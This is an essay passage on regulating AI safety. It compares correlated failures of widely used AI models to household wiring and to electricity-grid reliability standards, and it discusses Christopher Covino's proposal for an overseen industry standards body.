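A badly wired house can burn down without affecting the next town, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could leave insurers with losses from many customers at once. Makrehchi says AI safety incidents can now spread around the world in hours, though the Slammer computer worm spread faster than that in 2003.

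Safety improvements can reach users faster through shared software than through household wiring. Anthropic put a new filter into Fable 5 for every user within weeks of the June order, whereas arc-fault breakers will take decades to reach most houses. Open-weight models don't have this advantage.

For AI faults that affect many users at once, the electricity grid is a better precedent than electrical safety in the home. Christopher Covino, a policy adviser writing for CEPA, recalls that after the 2003 blackout Congress let an industry association write and enforce reliability standards, with a federal commission approving them. He proposes the same arrangement for AI developers. He also notes that hospitals must have backup generators, but nobody treats this as a reason to excuse the power company for outages.

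Grid companies have a reason to make each other careful, which AI developers largely lack. Their networks are physically connected, so one company's failure can black out its neighbours. An AI developer may instead gain customers when a rival has an accident. Covino accepts that concerns about lax standards and self-policing would be valid, and wants a technically competent agency to oversee the association. He also admits that the grid's arrangement took decades to develop. The industry set up its association after a blackout in 1965, and its standards were voluntary for some forty years.
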